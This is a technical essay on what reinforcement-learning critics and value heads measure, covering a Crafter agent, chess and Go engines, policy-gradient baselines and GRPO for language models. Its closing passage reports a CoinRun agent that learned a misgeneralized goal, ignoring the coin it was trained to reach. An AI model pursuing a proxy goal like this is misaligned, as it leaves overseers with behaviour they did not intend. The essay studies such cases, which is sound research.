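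PPO's critic doesn't take a maximum, so it should largely avoid this bias. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports an experiment that added random noise to the values used in the updates. Learning with a maximum produced values above the optimal ones, but the noise had little effect when learning averaged over the policy's own actions.

PPO critics for language models make other errors. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that they distinguish between whole responses but miss changes in value within one response. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compared such a critic's estimates with reference values from sampled continuations and found that the critic's error generally grew as the response went on. At the end of a response, the critic ranked pairs of states correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 94% for a modified critic. A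 rise or fall in a critic's output during a task may be partly due to such errors.

### A critic in the game Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined a PPO critic in more detail than most studies do. Their agent played Craftax-Classic, a fast implementation of Crafter, which is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to mining a diamond. It also receives 0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses.

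Crafter is a good place to separate worth from chance because its code sets the worth of each achievement. An achievement is worth 1 until the agent gets it and 0 for the rest of the episode. Apart from the small health rewards, a correct value estimate can change only with the number of achievements left and the agent's prospects of reaching them.

Naderi and colleagues froze the agent after 10 billion training steps with γ at 0.99, then recorded 10,000 new episodes with a median length of 632 steps. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of them, which is ordinary for this game. *SCALAR* (2026) reports 35–40% for most of its baseline agents and attributes the low rate to a large map that takes longer to explore than agents typically survive. At the start of an episode, the diamond can therefore add only about 0.35 to a correct estimate, before discounting, but it adds nearly 1 when the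 agent is standing in front of one with the right pickaxe.

To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers changed one part of a recorded state and ran the critic on both versions. They predicted beforehand which version should have the higher value and counted how often the critic's values matched. For instance, getting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so a state with both should have a higher value than a state that lacks either or both. The values matched this prediction in 95.61% of 3,483 states. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the match rate was 87.67%. Replacing a ripe plant with an unripe one lowered the value in 99.31% of cases, by 0.652 on average. The reward for eating the plant was 1 throughout. An unripe plant can still ripen, so the edit only reduced the chance of getting that reward and delayed it.

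Over an episode, the critic's output began high, dropped quickly as the agent collected achievements, and then stayed near zero. In one plotted episode, the agent had nearly all the achievements other than the diamond by step 300, and the value stayed very low until the agent found a diamond at step 610. A correct forecast of future reward would follow much the same course.

The agent has no memory, however, so its critic must infer from the current state how many achievements are left. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory to do this. From each episode they took one state 20% of the way through and another at 80%, and swapped the inventories. In 89.1% of pairs, the late inventory gave a lower value than the early one in both states. This makes sense if a critic learns the average over what it can't observe. Agents carrying iron tools have usually collected most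 of the rewards already, so the average return from such states is low.

Because of the same habit, states with stone and a wooden pickaxe typically had lower values than states with stone and no pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. Having the pickaxe makes the next reward easier to get, but it is also evidence that the agent has already received the reward for making it. Reading the estimate as desire would therefore imply that the agent wants stone less when it has the tool to collect it.

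The water and food comparisons look more like wanting. Naderi and colleagues took states from five steps before the agent drank and computed how much the value fell when they replaced all visible water with grass. They set health to 2 or 9 and the agent's internal water level to 0 or 9. They expected water to add the most value when both levels were low, and to add more than zero. This held in 82.25% of 9,473 states. The same test with cows, which the agent eats, gave the expected result in 83.24% of 9,692 states. The internal level had the more consistent effect. At low health, water added more value for a thirsty agent than for a well-watered one in 98.47% of states.

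The critic's pattern resembles an animal's desire for water, which grows with thirst, but the agent's reward for drinking doesn't depend on thirst. Water prevents health losses and keeps the agent alive to collect other rewards, especially when the agent is close to dying of thirst, and the critic has learned to reflect this in its estimates. These differences are still better evidence about motivation than the height of the estimate, because they compare two versions of one situation within one agent. They don't show whether the agent would go further for water when thirsty, since Naderi and colleagues ran their edits on the critic and not on the policy.

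### Depression or a low forecast

In the study, 69.0% of episodes ended with the agent in lava, including 78.0% of those where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the others. The critic's estimate just before the agent entered the lava was negative in 71.84% of cases. The agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, although it had full health in 57.2%. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed states" and compare the agent to successful people who turn to self-destructive behaviour after getting everything they wanted.

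The reward function provides a simpler explanation. An agent that starves from full health loses nine points of health, or 0.9 in reward before discounting, while stepping into lava carries no penalty. According to EnvPool, a software library that includes the game, lava ends the episode in this version, so no later reward or penalty counts. Staying alive can lower the return even for a healthy agent with every achievement. If it loses a point of health on the next step and recovers it ten steps later, the two rewards add up to −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once the remaining achievements are few or out of reach, stepping into lava can give the higher return.

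In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. Death, after which nothing more happens, has a value of zero. If all rewards are at least zero and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. A designer can turn the first kind of agent into the second by shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to a range of −1 to 0. The same effect made the mail robot prefer the shorter episode when every step had a reward of −3.

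Naderi and colleagues also trained a second agent with an extra penalty of −2 for dying, in lava or otherwise. It stopped ending its episodes in the lava, and did much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. The result fits the plainer explanation. At γ = 0.99, delaying death by 100 steps reduces the discounted penalty from 2 to about 0.73, and that reduction is larger than anything the agent could lose by starving. The penalty therefore made dying worse compared with staying alive. It can't raise the return of any policy, so we wouldn't expect it to help if low value estimates in themselves drove the agent into the lava.

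The negative estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, on either reading. If the policy were certain to step into the lava, the correct estimate just before would normally be 0, because that step brings no reward and ends the episode. A negative estimate can be correct only if the policy often does something else in the same state. Naderi and colleagues don't compare the critic's predictions with the returns that followed, or report how often the estimate was negative in similar states where the agent stayed out of the lava. Some of the deaths may also have been accidents, and each version of the agent comes from a single training run.

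Depression involves more than expecting little, since someone with low but accurate expectations would cheer up when their prospects improved. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) describes depression as partly a blunted reaction to reward, and tries to separate insensitivity to the reward itself from insensitivity to the prediction errors that drive learning. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, depressed patients are less willing to work for rewards, but they don't reliably rate sweet drinks as less pleasant than other people do. *Computational Psychiatry* says that sadness and lack of energy are common and usually pass, but become dangerous when they form a vicious circle that good influences don't break.

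A few experiments could distinguish the two in Crafter. Researchers could run the agent many times from the same late state and compare its average return with the critic's estimate. If the return were consistently higher, the critic would be pessimistic rather than accurate. They could also train the agent in a version of the game where a visible signal sometimes means that an old achievement pays again. An agent that merely expected little would go after the renewed reward, and its critic's estimate would rise. The most direct test would offer the same reward early and late in an episode, with the same odds and delay, and measure how much health the agent would give up for it. If it gave up as much late as early, the low estimates would reflect how little was left to win. If it gave up less late in the episode, even with the alternatives matched, the comparison with depression would have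 some support.

The evidence so far favours the low forecast. The critic's estimate rose when the agent found a diamond late in the plotted episode, and the diamond edits show that the estimate responds to a reward within reach. But those edits used only states just before the agent collected the diamond, so they don't show how often the agent passed up a diamond it could have collected.

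## What the value heads of chess and Go programs report

Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero receive a reward only for the result of a game. The reward for winning stays the same throughout, so a change in the value estimate during play reflects only a change in the predicted result. Spectators still tend to see moods in these programs. They have described play as slack when a program was ahead and petulant when it was behind, as if it had come to care less about winning or to resent losing.

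### How AlphaZero uses its estimate

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network, which has a policy head that gives a probability for each move in a position and a value head that gives a number v between −1 and 1. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Each game has an outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² in the positions from those games. So v ends up close to the average outcome from similar positions. A v of 0.4 could stand for 70% wins and 30% losses, or for 40% wins and 60% draws. The length of the game doesn't affect z, which is +1 for a win in 20 moves or in 200.

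To choose a move, AlphaZero searches ahead. During training it runs 800 simulations per move, each of which follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet examined. The value head evaluates that position, and the result enters the running average of every move that led there. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for picking which move to follow in KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's design. At each point the simulation takes the move c with the highest

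V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far after the move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total number of simulations for all the moves available at that point. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well, and the second is larger for moves that have a high policy probability but few simulations.

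Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has received 79 and move B has received 21. A has a policy probability of 0.7 and an average value of 0.10, while B has a policy probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0.30. A scores 0.10 + 0.096 = 0.196 and B scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the next simulation goes to B. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move that has received the most simulations.

Now subtract 0.9 from both values, so that the program expects to lose after either move. B still leads by the same margin and the search continues in the same way. It responds to differences between values, and their height drops out. (Doubling the values would matter, because the search would then follow them more closely and the policy less, much as a lower temperature makes an agent more decisive.)

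The differences affect play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, studied Leela Chess Zero in endgames where perfect play is known. In one position, a queen move wins and another only draws. The policy gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7% to 9.7%, but the value was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, so the search soon settled on the win. In another position, a drawing king move had a value of 0.91 and a winning one 0.85, and the search kept choosing the draw until it had run about 12,000 simulations. Both winning moves led to a forced win worth 1, so the gap between their values of 0.35 and 0.85 comes from the network's errors.

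### From one number to three

Leela's early networks had a single value output like AlphaZero's, which counted a draw as halfway between a loss and a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains why the developers replaced it with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Positions with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 and of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02 both have an expected result of 0, but the first game will probably have a winner and the second will almost certainly be drawn. The post compares two drawn games from a computer championship. In one, the rival program Stockfish's evaluation was exactly 0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50. In the other, Leela predicted a draw almost from the start.

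Leela Chess Zero's posts give different dates for this change. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* says that all networks from July 2019 onward have the new head, whereas *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* and *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* date it to version 0.21 of the software, in February 2019. Probably both dates are right, and the software could handle such networks before the main training runs produced them. The software also supported the moves-left head, a later addition, before those runs produced networks with it.

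Most chess interfaces take an evaluation in hundredths of a pawn and don't show the three probabilities, so Leela converts its expected result, q, with a formula. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announces that the developers have changed the formula again, to 90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q). This version displays a q of 0.5 as an advantage of about 0.9 pawns and a q of 1 as about 128 pawns. The displayed number can leap during the last moves of a won game because the tangent curve rises steeply as q approaches 1.

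### Changing what a draw is worth

Once the network gives three probabilities, somebody still has to decide how much a draw is worth before the program can compare positions. If a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw d, the value of a line of play is

P(win) − P(loss) + d × P(draw)

Suppose Leela is choosing between a quiet line A, with win, draw and loss probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and a sharp line B, with 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.15, so the program plays A. If a draw is instead worth −1, A scores −0.40 and B scores −0.10, so it plays B. The network's forecasts are the same in both cases. The program is indifferent between the lines when a draw is worth −1/7, or about −0.14, a value that depends only on the two sets of probabilities.

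When a draw counts as a loss, Leela's value estimates are lower, but it takes more risks to win. It accepts a 30% risk of losing instead of 10% to raise its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Treating the value estimate as a measure of how much Leela wants to win would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it wants to win less under this scoring.

Leela has a setting for d called DrawScore. In version 0.30 it applies from White's side, with 0 for normal chess and −1 for Armageddon, a format in which a draw counts as a win for Black. The developers write that the original setting, from March 2020, "didn't work as well as we hoped for". It had little effect on which openings Leela chose, and in Armageddon games between strong engines White's chances of winning were too slim.

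The effect on openings may be small because openings differ little in how often they lead to draws. In the formula, d shifts the gap between two lines by d times the difference in their draw probabilities. That difference is 0.35 for A and B, so they change places easily. But the strong networks of the time put the chance of a draw from the starting position at about 58%. If two openings lead to draws 58% and 56% of the time, setting d to −1 shifts the gap between them by only 0.02. The effect may also be small because the forecasts came mostly from self-play in which a draw was worth half a point. A program that avoids draws will play differently, and those forecasts may no longer be accurate for its games. The developers did try one training run that consisted entirely of Armageddon games.

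The motives specified for an agent can change a lot while its behavior hardly changes, when its available options don't differ in the respect that matters. Someone who tested DrawScore only by watching the openings might have thought Leela was indifferent to draws.

### Contempt, which changes the forecast

Users can also make Leela take risks without changing the value of a draw. Since version 0.30, it has had a setting for contempt, the chess term for playing as if the opponent is weaker. The user enters one side's strength and the difference between the two players, both in Elo, a rating system in which a larger gap predicts a more one-sided result. Leela then adjusts the win, draw and loss probabilities for those players. Against a weaker opponent, line A's probabilities might become 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, and line B's 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15.

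| Setting | Value of A | Value of B | Leela plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.15 | A |
| Draw worth −1 | −0.40 | −0.10 | B |
| Contempt, draw worth 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | B |

Both settings lead to the sharp line, but one changes the program's objective and the other changes its forecast. The developers warn users that entering a low rating changes only the forecast. It doesn't make Leela play at that level, because the search can still find tactics far beyond it.

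Grandmaster Matthew Sadler set the program to simulate a 2700-rated player against a 2300-rated one, and made a series of videos called "Crazy Leela" about the wild openings that resulted. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the rating model in that version exaggerated such differences, and his settings were closer to 2300 against 1950 in the corrected model, probably much more contempt than he intended. Some of the program's apparent will to win therefore came from a poorly calibrated formula.

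Gambles with known odds would distinguish the two settings. Suppose Leela could choose between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The gamble is worth 2p − 1. If a draw is worth 0, Leela should accept the gamble whenever p is above 50%. Contempt doesn't change this, because the odds are fixed and there is no opponent to underestimate. If a draw is worth −1, Leela should accept a gamble with a 1% chance of winning. Ordinary chess positions don't have known odds, so the difference is hard to detect from games alone.

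### Aimless moves in won positions

A program that is a queen ahead may have twenty winning moves. If the value head gives each of them about 0.999, tiny errors in the network or the order of the search determine which one it plays, and it may move its king back and forth for a while before it checkmates. Leela's developers call this "shuffling". In 2020 they added the moves-left head, which predicts how long the game will continue, partly to make the search choose shorter wins.

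In Haque and colleagues' experiment, Leela almost never let a win slip, which suggests that its shuffling isn't a loss of interest in winning. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result under perfect play, from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss, so a winning move that wasted time didn't count. With the stronger of their two networks and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in about 54,000 positions with three pieces on the board and 714 in about 20.6 million positions with four. The program nearly always detected when a move would worsen the result and avoided it.

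Haque and colleagues leave to future work the question of how often Leela plays moves that keep a win but take it further from checkmate. Such moves could eventually turn the win into a draw, since a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. A network that takes the count of moves toward this limit as an input, as AlphaZero's does, can lower its estimate as the limit approaches, so it can value some winning moves more than others.

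The moves-left head does add a kind of preference. A win is still worth 1, but the program now favors the quicker of two certain wins, which its old objective valued equally.

### Slack moves and KataGo's utility

A game of Go ends with a margin of points, and human players usually prefer a bigger one. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, puzzled commentators by playing moves that gave up points for no obvious reason. Irpan (2016) explained during the match that such a program maximises its chance of winning, and DeepMind (2017) describes AlphaGo's value network as a predictor of the winner. Suppose one move wins by half a point with 99% probability and another wins by 20 points with 95% probability. AlphaGo would play the first, and a commentator who counted points would think it was trying less hard.

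Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, reports that one professional called AlphaGo's move 80 in the first game "slack". He wonders whether the program had already calculated that it was winning and played the move to remove the remaining risk. If he is right, the program was trying harder to win, since its only goal was to win by any margin.

Other moves lose points without making the win any safer. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) points out that AlphaGo and its successors treat all winning final positions as equal, so they may give away points this way late in a decided game. These moves can look the same on the board as the first kind, but the program's estimates of its winning chances would tell them apart. The estimates would differ between a move of the first kind and its alternatives, even though the commentator missed the difference, but would be the same for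 a move of this kind and its alternatives.

Pasqualini and colleagues also trained a network to predict the margin of points on a small 9 × 9 board. Their program lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it had been clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions where a narrow win was available, it repeatedly tried to increase its score and lost by overreaching. Its training also stalled early, so a weak network may partly explain these losses, but the games show that chasing more points can conflict with trying to win.

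KataGo combines the two. Its search maximises a sum in which the result contributes 1 or −1 and the final margin x contributes

0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin that the network expected when the search began. The arctangent flattens out, so the score can never contribute more than 0.4 in either direction, and a certain win by any margin is better than a certain loss by any margin.

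This lets us work out how much KataGo values points compared with winning. Suppose it expects to win by 10 on a full 19 × 19 board. A safe finish at 10 is worth 1, and a finish at 15 is worth 1.066. If trying for the extra five points risks a loss by half a point, which is worth −1.129, KataGo should accept a risk of up to about 3%. In the first two days of training, when Wu had set the weight of the score to 0.5, the limit would have been about 3.7%. These percentages measure the motive far better than the 1.066 does, because they show what chance of losing the program would accept for the points.

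KataGo resets x₀ at every search, so an expected lead of 10 and an expected lead of 60 both contribute zero. The reset keeps the program sensitive to points when it is far ahead. If x₀ stayed at 0, a program leading by 60 would be on the flat part of the curve, where each extra point adds about 0.001 to the sum, an eleventh of what it adds in an even game.

KataGo still chooses moves mainly by their effect on the result. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared its moves with those of an exact solver in Go endgames. In 345 positions taken from one problem, a strong network with a small search always found a move that kept the best result, but it found the locally most valuable move only 73.8% of the time.

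They also describe a position where the estimates were flat for a different reason. KataGo failed to distinguish winning moves from losing ones, even though winning was the one thing it was built to pursue. Its estimated chance of winning stayed high for both, and with a longer search it switched from a winning move to a losing one.

### Desperate moves in lost positions

AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee Sedol. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* says the program went "from godlike play to kyu-level petulance" (kyu are the amateur grades). It made threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or reduced its later opportunities.

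A program that maximises its chance of winning takes no account of how much it loses by. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of winning after any sound move and 2.1% after a crude threat. It will make the threat, even if that probably leads to a heavier defeat. KataGo's author gives a similar example in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, where the program passes up a safe loss by about 4 points for a complicated line that loses by 20 on average but sometimes wins. A player that had stopped wanting to win would have little reason to make either choice. If AlphaGo's threats also spoiled its later chances, as Kierulf believes, then its estimates were wrong too, and an error could easily reverse a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

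In games at material odds, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, so a program giving odds has a bad position from the first move. A network trained on games against itself forecasts a probable loss whatever it plays, because its forecasts are based on play against an opponent who makes few mistakes. The contempt feature corrects the forecast for an opponent likely to make more. For knight odds, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 and a contempt of 250, and Sadler (2024) credits the feature with making possible a knight-odds match between Leela and grandmaster David Navara.

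Contempt wasn't enough when more pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play quickly got worse, especially without bishops, which the network "seemed to hallucinate" back onto the board. The developers then used a network trained on games in which White was the stronger player. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks trained for specific odds were much stronger than ordinary Leela with contempt.

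More search doesn't always help an engine that starts the game with fewer pieces. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who warns of "significant factual uncertainty", says that without contempt the odds network played worse beyond about 1,000 simulations, because the search refuted its best moves. A trap, for example, is a good move against an opponent who may fall into it. But the longer the search runs while assuming perfect replies, the lower it rates the trap, until it rates it no higher than an ordinary losing move.

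Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records that the odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, starting without a queen in most of them. Contempt had improved play at odds by changing the estimated probabilities of the outcomes, without changing how much a win was worth. The program's earlier weakness at odds is therefore poor evidence that it had a weaker motive to win. It needed a forecast in which some moves gave better chances than others.

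### Resignation

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also resign when their value estimate falls below a threshold, which for AlphaZero was a 5% chance of winning in the matches Silver and colleagues report. This looks like the clearest case of a value estimate working as motivation, since the program stops playing once the estimate is low enough.

Resigning is a bad choice by AlphaZero's own objective. If the game can only end in a win or a loss, a 5% chance of winning gives an expected result of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, and resigning gives −1. The objective has no penalty for playing on, so a program that chose actions only to maximize its expected result would never resign. The engineers added the resignation rule separately, and it saves computing time.

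A resignation point could measure strength of motivation if the agent itself weighed the penalty for playing on. Suppose that penalty were 0.10, in the same units as the result. An agent with a gap of 2 between a win and a loss would resign once its chance of winning fell below 5%. An agent with a gap of 4 would play on until its chance fell below 2.5%, because winning mattered more to it relative to the penalty. AlphaZero's threshold reflects no such trade-off, because the engineers could move it to 1% or 10% without changing the value head.

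KataGo doesn't resign during self-play. When the losing side's estimated chance of winning has been below 5% for five turns in a row, the program lowers its search limit from as many as 1,000 simulations per move towards 200 as the chance approaches zero. Wu's reasons for playing out lost games with less effort are practical. The reduced search finishes the games sooner, and playing them out gives cleaner training data than resigning would. Both sides can still gain by playing well, because points count towards KataGo's utility even when the result is no longer in doubt.

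## Whether the critic's estimate governs what the agent does

The premise that the critic's estimate governs what the agent does holds for some agents and not others, depending on what the program uses the estimate for. AlphaZero's search compares lines of play by their estimated values, so tampering with its value head would change the moves it plays. But if a simulated robot was trained with PPO, altering or deleting its critic after training would not change how it walks.

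### Four causal roles

In Q-learning, the estimates determine which action the agent takes. The mail robot compares 8.1 for turning left with 4 for turning right, and if an engineer overwrote the 8.1 with a 3, the robot would turn right on its next visit to the junction. Chess and Go programs like AlphaZero use the estimate to guide a search, then choose a move based on the search results.

PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) use the critic's estimate only to train the actor. The trained actor turns an observation into action probabilities without using the critic's output. Plain REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, has no critic. It makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. GRPO, which many developers now use to train language models, also has no critic.

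| Role of the estimate | Examples | What happens if someone changes the estimate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action | Q-learning, DQN | the action changes as soon as the ranking does |
| Guides a search | AlphaZero, KataGo | the search favours different lines |
| Trains the actor | PPO, A2C | nothing, unless training resumes |
| Absent | REINFORCE, GRPO | there is no estimate to change |

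For agents in the first two rows, the critic's estimate governs what the agent does by construction. The third row is harder to judge, because a critic that has no influence on the actor after training may still have shaped everything the actor learned to do. How closely the actor's behavior reflects the critic's estimate depends on how training uses that estimate.

### Why the height of the estimate cancels out

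Write π(a|s) for the probability that the actor takes action a in state s, and ∇ for the direction in which to move the actor's weights to increase a quantity fastest. After an action with return G, REINFORCE moves the weights by an amount proportional to

G ∇log π(a|s)

An actor-critic method subtracts a baseline b(s) from G, usually the critic's estimate V(s), so that an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. To see what the baseline does on average, we weight its contribution for each action by the probability of that action:

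b(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s), so the probabilities cancel and leave

b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline therefore doesn't change the average update, however wrong it is.

Suppose the mail robot turns left 80% of the time, and a single weight controls that probability through the usual logistic function. Then ∇log π is 0.2 for turning left and −0.8 for turning right. The table gives the update to the weight under three baselines, with positive numbers making a left turn more likely:

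| Baseline at the junction | Update after turning left | Update after turning right | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.62 | −3.20 | +0.656 |
| 7.28 (the correct value) | +0.16 | +2.62 | +0.656 |
| 1,000 | −198.38 | +796.80 | +0.656 |

A critic that values the junction at 1,000 trains the same preference, on average, as one that values it at 7.28. But the higher estimate makes individual updates much noisier, which would probably ruin training in practice. Engineers want an accurate critic because it reduces this noise.

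Even the size of the advantages may have little effect on the final policy. The average update here is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two returns, where p is the probability of turning left. The update is positive until p reaches 1, whether the gap is 4.1 or 0.1. With enough training, both robots would always turn left, though the one with the smaller gap would take longer to learn to do so. The size of the gap does affect the final policy if the designer rewards randomness, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that designers often add an entropy term to such objectives. If the entropy has a weight of β, training settles where the odds of turning left are exp(gap/β) to 1, with β acting as the temperature.

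The proof assumes that, given the state, the baseline doesn't depend on which action the actor takes, but it doesn't require the critic and the actor to have the same information. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave their critics information that the actor didn't have. The critic received the reference answer and a solution for mathematics problems, and the grading tests and the target state for tasks in a computer terminal. Such a critic's estimate might drop as soon as the actor makes a mistake, long before anything in the actor could reflect it, so the estimate can't be a measure of the agent's own expectation of success, let alone its eagerness.

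### When the critic's errors reach the actor

The baseline cancels because it depends only on the state where the agent acts. Many methods also use the critic's estimate for states that come later, which is called bootstrapping. With one step of bootstrapping, the estimated advantage is the error from temporal-difference learning:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) cancels as before, but V(s′) doesn't, because the action affects the next state s′. If the critic overestimates the value of one of the possible next states, training will push the actor towards actions that lead to it.

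The first square of the corridor has a correct value of 9, but suppose the critic estimates it at 4. Turning left then looks worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 for the letter, so training makes the robot turn right more often. The error may last, because the critic has few chances to learn what is at the end of the corridor if the robot seldom enters it.

Errors in the critic's estimates matter only if they differ between the options, as with overestimation in Q-learning. In a task that never ends, an error that is the same in every state leaves the average update to the policy unchanged.

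PPO usually mixes estimates that look ahead by different numbers of steps, and a setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the mixture. At λ = 1, training uses the actual return minus the baseline, and errors in the critic add noise but no bias. At lower settings, training relies more on the critic's predictions. In the variants that Wei and colleagues tested, the actual return had a weight of about 51%, 14% or 0.0045% at the first step of a long episode. In the variant with the lowest weight, the actor learned about its early steps almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

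Wei and colleagues measured how far a critic shifts the actor's updates away from the true policy gradient, the direction that would raise the expected return fastest. For two simulated control tasks, they estimated this gradient from about two million episodes and compared it with the average direction of each method's updates. In the harder task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, every version of PPO was less closely aligned with the true gradient than GRPO at every measurement from update 500 onwards. The version that relied most on its critic moved further from the gradient as training went on. The critic is meant to reduce noise, and PPO's updates were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. Averaging over more episodes also reduces noise but doesn't remove bias, and in six of seven settings GRPO overtook the most critic-dependent version once the batches were large enough.

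So the critic influences the actor through differences between its estimates for the states an action might lead to. An observer couldn't tell from a high estimate at the junction alone which way training had pushed the robot.

### Language models often have no critic

PPO was the standard method when developers first trained language models on human feedback. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) explains that PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the language model as the actor, the critic, a frozen reference model that limits how far the actor drifts, and a reward model that scores the responses. The critic is often as large as the language model, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), so leaving it out saves a lot of memory.

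GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between responses. Suppose the model answers the same question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The standard version then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so a good step in a wrong answer becomes less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

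The group average is a rough value estimate for the question. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity this way. But the training code keeps the average for only one update, and no part of the network outputs it, so nobody can read it from the finished model.

Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 model to reason well. The usual reasons they list are that critics take up memory, add complexity and give unreliable value estimates. Critics have since partly returned, mostly for agents that work through long tasks, where sampling a group of attempts takes a lot of computation. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAO, a method that makes one attempt per task. SAO has no group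 to average over, so it needs a good critic, and its developers found that they had to train the critic on a lot of data beforehand.

The comparison by Wei and colleagues suggests that critics may become common again for training agents on long tasks with small batches. They trained a small language model to carry out tasks in a terminal, with up to 64 turns each. Both versions of PPO beat GRPO, by up to 5.9 percentage points, when each update used 128 or 512 attempts, and all three methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. On mathematics problems, GRPO caught up at smaller batch sizes. *Li²SAO* (2026) similarly found that GRPO did better on reasoning tasks, while a lightweight copy of SAO did better on agentic ones. Some researchers still train agents without a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Hu, Zhang and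 colleagues at NVIDIA also make one attempt per task, but they use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Their method remained stable for 1,450 updates on a model with 30 billion parameters.

An open language model from 2025 or 2026 therefore quite likely had no critic. If it had one, the critic may be a separate network that the developers never released. *Li²SAO* describes the pretrained critic behind SAO as closed-source. Developers of closed models may use critics more than the open-source community does, but outsiders couldn't read those either. Even if somebody obtained a critic, it would belong to the third row of the table, so changing its output would not change the model's next answer.

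### An agent that walked past its critic's favourite place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reports a case where an actor and its critic favored different outcomes, although training the actor on the critic's estimates could have made them agree. The paper studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

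Their main environment was CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

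To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues ran it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most, and the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are weaker evidence, since they acknowledge that the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

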